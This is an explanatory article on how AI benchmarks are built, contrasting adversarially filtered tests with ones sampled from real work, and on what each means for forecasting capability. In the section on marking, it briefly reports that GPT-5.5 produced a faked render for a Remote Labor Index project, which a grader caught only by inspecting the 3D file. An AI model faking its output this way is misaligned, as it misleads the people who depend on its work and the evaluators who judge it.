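# Adversarially filtered and naturally sampled benchmarks in forecasting AI capability

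## Two ways of choosing test questions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. To compare AI models, researchers have each one attempt every item. A program, or sometimes a person or another model, marks the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of items it got right. A typical benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on academic and professional subjects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in late 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts.

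At that point MMLU scores gave little further information about the best models. This is usually called saturation, a term people use loosely. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but not near the maximum, as when five models are stuck at around 20%, they call the benchmark stagnated. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise expected in the scores, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks.

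The best models can quickly approach a benchmark's maximum score. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, came out in August 2024. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, lists the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page as of September 2026. The benchmark has 500 items, so first and third place are four items apart. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

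Forecasters use benchmarks because dated scores are among the few numerical records of AI capability over time. The basic method is to plot scores against release dates, fit a curve, and find when it crosses a threshold. A straight line soon predicts scores above 100%, so a common fix is to fit the odds of solving an item (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On SWE-bench Verified, Kaliaperumal estimates that the odds multiply by about 5.8 each year. At that rate, a score of 50% (odds of 1) rises to 85% after one year (odds of 5.8) and 97% after two.

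Others first merge many benchmarks into one index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks and extended the resulting trend line to October 2028, which they call a naive extrapolation. Any such extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. It also assumes that a score means the same thing at the start of the line as at the end. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) argues that a defensible dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system, not just a fitted curve. That system includes how designers chose the test items.

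### Filtered and sampled benchmarks

Benchmark designers choose test items from a larger set of candidates, called the pool. They can base the choice on what current models get wrong. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an academic test across more than a hundred subjects, tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and the organisers published 2,500 after human review. A benchmark made this way is called adversarially filtered, or filtered for short, and the models used to screen its questions are its filtering models. Around the test's release, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and o3-mini, the best model in the organisers' table, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. The organisers describe the low scores as "partially by design".

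A sampled benchmark instead draws its items from a defined population of real tasks, without regard to whether models can solve them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Its tasks come from the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. In the same year, models were failing nine in ten questions on Humanity's Last Exam, though the GDPval models were newer and the two benchmarks test very different kinds of work.

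A benchmark counts as sampled here if its designers choose items without regard to whether models answer them correctly, even if the choice is not random. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that designers deliberately favour items that are clearly answerable, have a checkable solution, and span a range of difficulty. This probably excludes work with no clear right answer.

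Many benchmarks fall between the two types. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions that experts wrote to be hard for people. Specialists in the field get about 65% and non-specialists with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by trimming a sample of real software problems. The aim was to deal with faults that made some of the original tasks impossible, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) is closer to the filtered end. Its designers replaced the tasks of an older suite with harder ones, using strong reference models to judge when a task was hard enough. They call the method "semi-adversarial" and warn that a fair comparison between the reference models and other models may not be possible.

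### Difficulty and the success curve

Working out what the choice of items does to a score requires some way of ordering items from easy to hard. One comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised school exams. In its simplest form each model has an ability $\theta$, each item has a difficulty $b$, and the chance that the model solves the item depends only on the difference:

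$$\Pr(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. A statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item's difficulty depends on how capable the failing models are as well as how many fail.

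Another option is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, as the evaluation group METR does for its software tasks. Time is a familiar unit, but the time a person needs is not the same as difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI rises with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

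A more basic objection applies to both scales. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that a difficulty scale calibrated on people or on current AI becomes circular or soon saturates, and that item response theory cannot give an item's difficulty before anything has solved it. The second point is a problem for filtered benchmarks because nothing has solved many of their items when they are added.

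A model's success curve plots its chance of solving an item against the item's difficulty, on any scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls this an "agent characteristic curve". It normally slopes down. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is one point on the curve. It is the human working time at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes.

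The success curve describes the model. The benchmark has a difficulty distribution, meaning how its items are spread from easy to hard. The expected score combines the two. If $s(z)$ is a model's chance of success at difficulty $z$, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the difficulties of the $n$ items, then in the formulation of Sun and colleagues

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

The score is the success curve averaged over the difficulty distribution. As an invented example, suppose questions come in three grades of difficulty. One benchmark is 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, and another is 10% easy, 20% medium and 70% hard.

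| | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items | Score, mostly easy benchmark | Score, mostly hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 60% | 10% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| Model Y | 97% | 80% | 30% | 78.5% | 46.7% |

Model X's score differs by 39 points between the two columns, and the gap between X and Y changes from 11 points to 18. If one model did better on easy items and the other on hard ones, their order could reverse. Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion can be no larger than the distance between the benchmark's difficulty distribution and the one you care about, multiplied by how steeply the gap between the models changes with difficulty.

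For a forecast about accountants' work, the relevant distribution of difficulty is presumably the one found in that work, which a sampled benchmark is meant to approximate. When there is no particular use in mind, Sun and colleagues suggest an even spread of difficulty as a neutral default. Of the 25 benchmarks they checked, 10 were far from even, deviating by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range.

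Hard items are also useful for telling strong models apart, since items that every model solves, or that every model fails, cannot do so. Ho and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is much more capable. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item best separates the leading models when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can solve. As models improve, a benchmark that keeps its old items has fewer and fewer items near that limit.

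The formula treats two items of equal difficulty as interchangeable, but a filtering model might have failed only one of them, by chance or because of some quirk of its own.

### METR's complaint

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They justified the new measure partly by arguing that existing benchmarks often used artificial tasks and were saturating ever more quickly. They also objected that designers often chose tasks "that current models struggle with compared to humans", which biases the comparison with human performance. They cited HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples in a footnote.

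A simple example reproduces the bias. Suppose a model and a person each solve 70 of the 100 items in a pool, and their failures are independent. If only the 30 items the model failed are kept, the model scores 0 out of 30 and the person scores about 21. The two did equally well on the full pool, so the gap comes entirely from how the items were selected.

HellaSwag fits the complaint closely. It asks for the sensible continuation of a short passage, and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) says its designers generated wrong answers to be difficult for models yet trivial for people. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well. Its questions typically require graduate-level expertise or very specific knowledge, so almost no one could answer many of them, and the comparison is really between models and an imaginary panel of specialists. Its organisers also kept questions that models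 later happened to get right, "instead of strongly adversarially filtering", as they put it. But the organisers still used models' failures to decide which questions went forward, which is what METR objects to.

The selection effect is real, but Kwa and colleagues also had reason to stress the faults of other benchmarks. They were arguing for a rival measure, built on tasks meant mostly to be realistic. Their criticism is about how models compare with people at one moment, and forecasters usually want to know other things too.

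### Level, rate and weaknesses

People use benchmarks to answer three questions, and often take the answer to one as the answer to another. The questions are how capable a model is now, compared with a person or with what a job requires (its level), how fast models are improving (the rate), and where a model fails (its weaknesses).

A benchmark can badly misstate the level of AI capability and still measure its rate of improvement about right. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months, and argued that their broad conclusion would hold even if the absolute figures were off by a factor of ten. The arithmetic supports them, since a tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings and so moves a forecast date by just under two years. An error in the rate matters more over a long forecast. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) requires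 7.4 doublings, which take a little over four years at seven months each and more than eight and a half years at fourteen. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks, which have more of the complications of real work, but improved on them at a similar pace. This reasoning assumes that the error in the level stays about the same size over time.

Rates are also hard to interpret, because the same improvement can look large or small depending on the items. In the item response formula, one extra unit of ability raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73% on items that match its old ability, but only from 1.8% to 4.7% on items four units harder. *Humanity's Last Exam* warns against drawing strong conclusions from small changes in scores near zero. An index that combines many benchmarks should have less of this problem, because some of its items are usually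 close to the models' level. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains such an index, reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

An average score can hide a specific weakness. A model that scores 90% may be failing one item in ten at random, or it may be failing every item that involves reading a chart. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Akhtar and colleagues caution that even near-identical scores at the top of a saturated benchmark may hide real differences in how robust the models are. A test can reveal a specific weakness without including items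 in realistic proportions, because a model that reliably misreads a certain kind of chart has that weakness however often such charts come up in real work.

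## How questions that models can solve are removed

How strictly benchmarks are filtered can vary greatly. It depends mostly on the pool of candidate questions, which models did the filtering, how many tries they had at each question, and whether people checked the questions before or after the filter. The number of tries matters because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model solves a question half the time, the question has a 50% chance of surviving one try but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving ten independent tries.

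### Replacing the wrong answers

People who write multiple-choice questions leave patterns in the answers, such as a typical length or a favourite phrase, and a model can use these patterns to score well without understanding the question. The early filters were meant to remove such patterns, which is a narrower aim than making questions hard. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a procedure for this and named it adversarial filtering.

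Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, one of which is normally the real one. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question. The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, find wrong endings that the classifier easily recognises, and swap up to two per question for endings it finds more plausible.
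4. Start again with a new split and a newly trained classifier, until its accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that used stylistic features, such as the length of an ending and the words in it. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then saw the real ending alongside five filtered ones. They ranked the real ending first or second about 74% of the time, and in those cases the researchers kept it as the right answer.

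This filter keeps every question and changes the wrong answers, so the situations in the benchmark remain roughly those in the video captions.

Adversarial filtering also protects only against models like the ones that did the filtering. Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, a few months after SWAG, and it soon scored over 86% on the benchmark. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark with better models. GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, wrote the wrong endings, and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, filtered them. The researchers also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. After filtering, crowd workers flagged machine-written endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced them. The researchers then kept the 70,000 passages on which workers were most likely to pick the right ending.

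People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best of any model tested, even though it had been used to filter the questions. The human check had made the questions somewhat easier for BERT again, and BERT-Large could also train on HellaSwag questions before taking the test. To guess how well future models would do on the benchmark, Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT and tested BERT-Large on them before any human check. It scored 63%.

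### Removing predictable items

WinoGrande is a set of sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. A typical item says that a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because the ___ is too large, and the model has to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase". Changing "large" to "small" flips the answer, so writers produced the sentences in pairs. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected 77,000 of these sentences from crowd workers and had three other workers check each one. About 53,000 passed this check, which took place before the filter ran.

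The filter is an algorithm called AFLite. It discards whole items, and it does so without asking a full model to answer them. The researchers first used 6,000 of the items to adapt RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to the task, and set those items aside. RoBERTa then turned each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In every cycle AFLite trains 64 simple linear classifiers on these embeddings, each on a different random set of 10,000 items, and has them predict the answers to the items they did not train on. Each item $e$ gets a predictability score:

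$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } e}{\text{number of predictions for } e}$$

AFLite removes the 500 items with the highest scores, provided those scores are at least 0.75, and begins another cycle. It stops when fewer than 500 items qualify. With these settings, each item gets about 50 predictions in the first cycle and about 12 in the last, because the pool shrinks while the training sets stay the same size. After about 70 cycles, 12,282 items remained.

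This filter is fairly mild. Guessing is right half the time on a two-way choice, so a classifier can predict an item's answer well above chance and the item can still pass the filter. RoBERTa itself, trained on the full training set, scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

AFLite often removes one sentence of a pair and leaves its twin. This weakens the original safeguard, which was that a model ignoring the key word would get exactly one of the two right. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining items have lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives a figure of slightly more than half.

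### Writing against a live model

In the procedures above, filtering starts after the writers have finished. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from putting a model in the loop, where writers see the model's answer immediately and can try something else. The questions are then selected from every draft the writers typed, and the writers get better at finding the model's weak spots as they go.

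In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and asked for a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The model predicted which of the three it was, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each. If the model was right, the worker wrote another statement, up to 5 times per passage in the first round and 10 in the two later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. The statements that the model classified correctly went into the training data, and the test set contains only statements that it got wrong and whose labels were verified.

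BERT-Large was the filtering model in round one, and it scored 0% on that round's test set because the set consists of examples it had misclassified. For the later rounds, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. RoBERTa scored 19% on round two and 20% on round three, below the 33% expected from guessing.

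To build the AdversarialQA dataset, Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions about a passage and highlight the answers in the text. If a model's answer overlapped enough with the writer's, the writer had to try again. The researchers did this with three separate models, BiDAF (an older and weaker system), BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Three other people then attempted every validation and test question, and the researchers dropped any that none of them could answer. The share of answerable questions fell from 88% with BiDAF as the filter to 83% with RoBERTa. Among the answerable questions, people's scores for word overlap with the expected answer fell from 78.5 to 73.7. Stronger filters therefore produced questions that were harder for people too, or at least less clear. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not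 Be Fair* (2021) also found that stronger filtering models led to harder items, but could not determine whether the process unfairly lowers the filtering model's own score.

Kiela and colleagues (2021) built this loop into a public website, Dynabench. Visitors write items to try to fool a live model, other people check the ones that succeed, and the organisers can then start another round with a stronger model. A Dynabench score therefore means little unless you know which round it comes from.

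### Searching through natural data

Real data can also be filtered. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-A is a much harder set covering 200 of the same kinds of object. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded user-labelled images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They removed the photograph if either version recognised the object in any crop or gave the right label more than 15% confidence.

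Filtering reduced 81,413 dragonfly images to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often any one mistake could appear, such as a Persian cat being classified as a lynx, which left 1,452. Graduate students picked 80 of those by hand, checking that each image was clear and showed only one of the benchmark's object types. The final benchmark has 7,500 photographs. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got around 2% right, although ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on normal photographs of the same objects.

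ImageNet-A is a filtered benchmark, though it is easy to mistake for a sampled one because its images are unaltered photographs of real things such as dragonflies and cats. Results on it are almost no guide to how often a classifier fails on photographs in general, because the filter removed the ones that classifiers handle well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filters for language datasets usually removed only the easiest items, whereas theirs also removed those of medium difficulty and kept only the hardest.

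### A gate on submissions

Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions written by experts and filtered against models at submission. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question before its writer could submit it. o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted the questions that had no images.

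Every model had to get a question wrong if it had an exact answer. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers give two rules that don't quite match. One requires all but one of the models to fail, which allows for a lucky guess. The other requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. If one of four models correctly answers an image question with five options, their average accuracy is 25%, which meets the first rule but not the second, because random guessing would average 20%.

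Some of the 70,000 attempts may have been revised versions of the same question, because the organisers encouraged authors to revise a question, for example by adding answer choices, when a model got it right through faulty reasoning. The share of different questions that stumped the models may therefore have been higher than 13,000 in 70,000.

Human reviewers then checked the questions in two rounds, which left about 6,000 candidates. The public set of 2,500 questions (about 3,000 in the first release) and a private set both came from these. Under the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers were to reject questions that were too simple and that models could answer, and to discard any exact-answer question that a model had got right, so human review was partly a second filter for difficulty. It was a weaker check on the answer key, because reviewers did not have to verify a solution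 that would take them more than five minutes.

The organisers filtered the questions once more after release. They ran models with web search over the questions, looked at those that a model could answer only by searching, and removed the ones that were easy to find online, but scores barely changed.

### Trimming a finished benchmark

Cutting down an existing benchmark takes less work than writing new questions. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied the AFLite filter to ImageNet and to SNLI, an older test of the same kind as Adversarial NLI. The best model's score fell by 30 points on SNLI and by 20 on ImageNet. The models were no worse than before, and all the remaining questions came from the original datasets.

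The pool in such a case is the old benchmark, and any checking by people happened when that benchmark was made. Good models tend to "fail" questions with wrong answer keys, so trimming tends to keep those questions, and it is worth finding out whether anyone checked the items again afterward.

Some designers remove whole tasks instead of single items. In 2022, Google researchers published BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks from a suite of more than 200. They chose tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater, and they kept the easy items within those tasks.

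### Partial filters and filters against people

A filter can also remove only the questions that most of a group of models solve. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU from 2024, ran eight fairly small models on the original questions and dropped those that more than four answered correctly. A question that three of the eight solved stayed in, so no single model's failure determined which questions were kept. This should lower all models' scores by removing easy questions, with much less of the effect seen in Adversarial NLI, where the test set is a list of one model's mistakes.

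Rein and colleagues, who published GPQA in 2023, selected its questions using people's answers rather than models'. They hired specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write the questions. Two other specialists in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, and then three skilled people from other fields tried it with full access to the web. The Diamond subset broadly consists of the questions that both checking specialists got right and most of the non-specialists got wrong.

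As a result, the non-specialists' score is too low, as is the score of a model used to filter questions, and the specialists' score is too high. A model therefore looks too strong compared with the non-specialists and too weak compared with the specialists. This effect doesn't distort the model's own score, although that score still reflects questions that people chose for being hard.

### How much got past the filter

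Several of these projects report how many candidates survived the filtering models, before any later check by people.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Filtering models | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 47,000 checked sentences | Linear classifiers on RoBERTa embeddings | about 26% |
| Adversarial NLI, round one | Writers' drafts | BERT-Large | 30% |
| Adversarial NLI, round three | Writers' drafts | Several copies of RoBERTa | 17% |
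| AdversarialQA, weakest filter | Writers' questions | BiDAF | 59% |
| AdversarialQA, strongest filter | Writers' questions | RoBERTa | 44% |
| ImageNet-A, dragonflies | 81,413 photographs | Two versions of ResNet-50 | 11% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 70,000 attempts | Four to six leading models | about 19% |

A low share of questions kept can mean a strict filter or an easy pool, so the rows don't rank the benchmarks by how strict their filters are. But the share helps show how well the filtering model handled the questions before filtering, which its score on the finished benchmark doesn't. BERT-Large scored zero on round one of Adversarial NLI, yet people who could see its answers and were trying to fool it succeeded with only 30% of their drafts, or 18% after other people had checked the labels.

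### A checklist for reading a benchmark's paper

Papers do not always announce a filter, and the details are often in an appendix. These are the things to look for, roughly in the order in which they are easiest to find:

1. Model names in the section on how the dataset was built. Every benchmark paper names models when it reports scores. A model that appears before the final number of items is probably a filtering model. Phrases such as "difficulty check", "model in the loop" and "challenging subset" are other signs.
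2. Whose failures counted. If only people's did, as in GPQA, be careful with the human baselines and less worried about the model scores.
3. The exact filtering models and their versions. Mark them in any table of results, along with close relatives. Their scores may be too low compared with everyone else's.
4. The rule for keeping an item. It makes a difference whether all the models had to fail or only most of them, and how many tries each one had. ImageNet-A's ten crops and two classifiers make up to twenty chances to throw an image out.
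5. Whether writers saw the model's answers. If they did, expect items to cluster around whatever that model was bad at, and expect the count of candidates to include rewrites.
6. What the filter acted on. It may have replaced wrong answers (HellaSwag), dropped single items (WinoGrande) or dropped whole tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).
7. When people checked the items, and what they were checking. A check that comes before the filter cannot catch the faulty questions that the filter goes on to concentrate. Reviewers who judge difficulty are not necessarily verifying answers.
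8. Changes after release, such as the removal of searchable questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Scores from before and after may refer to different sets of items.
9. The discarded items. The WinoGrande team released about 31,000 sentences that AFLite had removed. With those, anyone can test a new model on something close to the full pool and see what the filter did to its score.

Even if a paper mentions none of this, its scores can be evidence of filtering. Random guessing on three-choice questions gives about 33% accuracy. If a capable model scores 19% on a thousand such questions, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, and someone most likely selected the questions based on mistakes made by that model or a similar one.

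## How questions are sampled from real work

The designers of a sampled benchmark usually take four steps:

1. Name the population of tasks that the score should represent, such as bug reports on open-source software.
2. Draw tasks from that population.
3. Package each task so that a model can attempt it away from the colleagues, files and half-finished projects it came from.
4. Decide what counts as success, and who or what judges it.

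Designers who sample tasks from real work don't filter on model failures, but they still discard many tasks, mostly because a task depends on too much background or because nobody can mark it reliably. These tasks are probably also harder than average for AI, so discarding them can raise scores, whereas filtering on model failures lowers scores.

### Bug fixes from open-source software

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench in 2023 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report problems with a project as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers merge or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and added or changed tests. They then ran the tests and dropped any pull request if the software would not install or the change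 did not make any failing test pass. This left 2,294, about one in 40.

A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them failed because of the bug and should now pass, while others already passed and should keep passing.

For SWE-bench Verified, three people checked each candidate problem for a clear description and fair tests, which eliminated more than two thirds of them. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the 500 that remain. By the annotators' estimates, an engineer who knows the code could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes, and 9% are feature requests. Brand and Denain attribute this to the selection process, because requiring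 tests with each change favours small, isolated bugs, and the annotators discarded vaguely worded issues that someone with more context might have solved.

The sample is narrow in other ways. Nearly half the problems come from Django, a framework for building websites, and half date from 2020 or earlier. Models have very likely seen the code in training, and perhaps the fixes too. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. The top models score 97%, so that conclusion seems fair for well-known public projects, allowing for some memorisation. The benchmark contains little design work and no private code, so a forecaster can't infer much about either from the 97%.

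Some of the issues suggest a fix, and other researchers have criticised them for leaking the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They are right if the aim is to measure how models handle the reports that projects receive, since removing these issues would make the sample less faithful. But the issues are too easy for testing whether a model can work out a fix from scratch.

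A SWE-bench score also depends partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. A forecaster who mixes scores from different scaffolds in one series can therefore mistake an improvement in the scaffold for an improvement in the model.

### Tasks written to cover a range of lengths

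METR mostly wrote its own tasks instead of collecting them from a record of past work. Its 2025 suite has 170:

- 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from a suite called HCAST. They take people between a minute and about 30 hours.
- 7 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, at eight hours each.
- 66 "software atomic actions", which take between one second and 30 seconds. In one of them the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

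METR added the very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task that took a person more than a minute. Its staff wrote all 66 of these tasks before seeing any AI attempt them, and developed the prompts on a separate set of tasks. These precautions guard against filtering about as well as a designer can. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues say only that the designers aimed for realism and did not try to make most tasks as hard as possible for models or people.

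METR's human times come mostly from over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Leaving out the failures could make the times too short, because people who gave up on a task might have needed much longer to finish it.

Many of METR's tasks are variations of one another, such as making a small crossword and then a larger one. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family of one, instead of nine times.

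METR did not sample the suite's tasks from a written-down population, so nobody can check how well they represent software work. METR's claim that the suite is realistic is based on its designers' judgement and on the follow-up tests described below.

### Occupations, freelance projects and client work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took nine sectors and picked the occupations in each with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. For each task, professionals supplied a request, its accompanying files and their own finished work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of the 44 occupations, and a task took a professional about seven hours on average. Every occupation counts equally in the overall score, whatever its total pay, so the score is not an estimate of the share of US output that AI could produce.

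*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that weighting by GDP is a mistake, because AI's impact is very uneven and anyone tracking frontier models should look at the fields where those models will matter most. GDPx, a rival benchmark, has 206 tasks from eleven such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Which work a benchmark should sample depends on the forecast. GDPx suits a question about research or high-value technical work, but it is likely to mislead on a question about the whole economy, because its designers chose fields where they already expected AI to be valuable.

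The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses completed freelance jobs. Its 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, took the original freelancers about 29 hours each on average. The index excludes work that needs back-and-forth with a client. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. These experts set up simulated client projects, with folders of documents and office software, and wrote tasks to carry out within them. The tasks are therefore plausible examples of the work, but they were not taken from real assignments.

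The scores on these benchmarks are very far apart:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | A leading score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The tests pass | 97.0% (September 2026) |
| GDPval | An expert prefers the model's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | The output meets every criterion on a marking list | 33.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
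| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |

The scores differ partly because they were measured at different times. The Remote Labor Index figure is from the benchmark's launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a marked rise since then. The kind of work also matters, since freelance projects often involve 3D models or video, which agents handle much less well than text. The standards for success are very different too. On GDPval, a model whose work was exactly as good as a professional's would score above 50%, because ties count in its favour. On APEX-Agents, work that misses one criterion out of ten scores zero.

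### Passing the marking and doing the job

Benchmarks rarely include tasks that can't be marked cheaply and reliably. Even for tasks that are included, the marking may cover only part of what an employer or client would care about.

On SWE-bench, a change can pass every test and still be badly written, or break something that the tests don't cover. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers judged that none was ready to merge as it stood. In a larger METR study, published in March 2026, maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed changes written by AI agents and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

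By that standard, a 60% score would mean that agents fixed about 30% of issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. The gap may be smaller for current models, because the study tested agents from 2024 and 2025. It would also shrink if agents could respond to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers normally do. Still, a forecast of how much of maintainers' work AI will take over should use the lower figure.

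People can judge finished work more fully, but they are slow and expensive, so designers often try an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge could track relative progress on the Remote Labor Index but could not replace people in measuring absolute capability. Judging a project properly requires opening its files in professional software and using that software competently, which is what current agents are worst at. For one project, GPT-5.5 produced a faked render, and catching it required opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. GDPval had a similar problem, as its automated grader agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with one another.

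Even for tracking progress, the judge has to stay the same, because upgrading it along with the models could make it stricter and hide real progress.

### Messy tasks and missing context

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much easier real work becomes when it is turned into a benchmark task. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for each of 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length alone.

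METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the trend line from 3.2 to 9 lowers the success rate by 47 percentage points, so a model that completes 80% of METR's tasks of some length would complete only about a third of research-like tasks of that length. This figure is rough because it goes beyond the range of the data, but it gives an idea of how far a score on tidy tasks could overstate performance on messy ones.

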